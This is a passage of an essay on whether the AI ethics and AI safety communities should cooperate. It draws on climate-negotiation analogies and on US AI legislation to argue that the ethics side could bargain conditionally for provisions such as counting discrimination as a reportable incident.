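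The climate record also supports the critics. Rich countries agreed in Cancún to give adaptation the same priority as mitigation, but they kept spending most of their climate money on mitigation. If vulnerable countries had treated the agreement as the end of the dispute, they would have had even less chance of getting money for adaptation.

Defenders of cooperation reply that no one has to give up their views to cooperate. Stix and Maas did not want the communities to merge, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend sharing problems while leaving some disagreements unresolved. They also accept that confrontation can be useful, for example by showing whose evidence is treated as authoritative. This answers the fear of being absorbed, but not the question of who would choose the shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also exclude the influence of funding from their study.

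A better reply is that concentrated power also worries many people in AI safety. Bengio complained that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI development, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, a complaint Gebru could also have made. The two camps would still disagree about whether to work with AI companies, but people within AI safety also disagree about this, as the statement about Anthropic showed.

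Refusing all cooperation also hurts the weaker side. The ten-year ban would have blocked laws against biased software as well as laws meant to prevent catastrophes, so people in AI ethics benefited from having more opponents of the ban. The *Lawfare* article argues that serious regulation is unlikely if its supporters cannot agree on why AI is dangerous. The Senate vote suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least when the aim is to block a measure.

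Developing countries won their place in the Paris Agreement while keeping their grievances against rich ones, because they negotiated as a bloc and could refuse to sign. People in AI ethics could bargain in a similar way. They might support a reporting law only if it counts discrimination as an incident and lets the people affected file reports themselves, and withdraw their support if legislators remove those parts. That would make cooperation much safer for them, but it works only when the other side needs their support. Rich countries could not get a climate treaty without developing ones, but California passed a law on catastrophic AI risks that doesn't cover biased hiring software.
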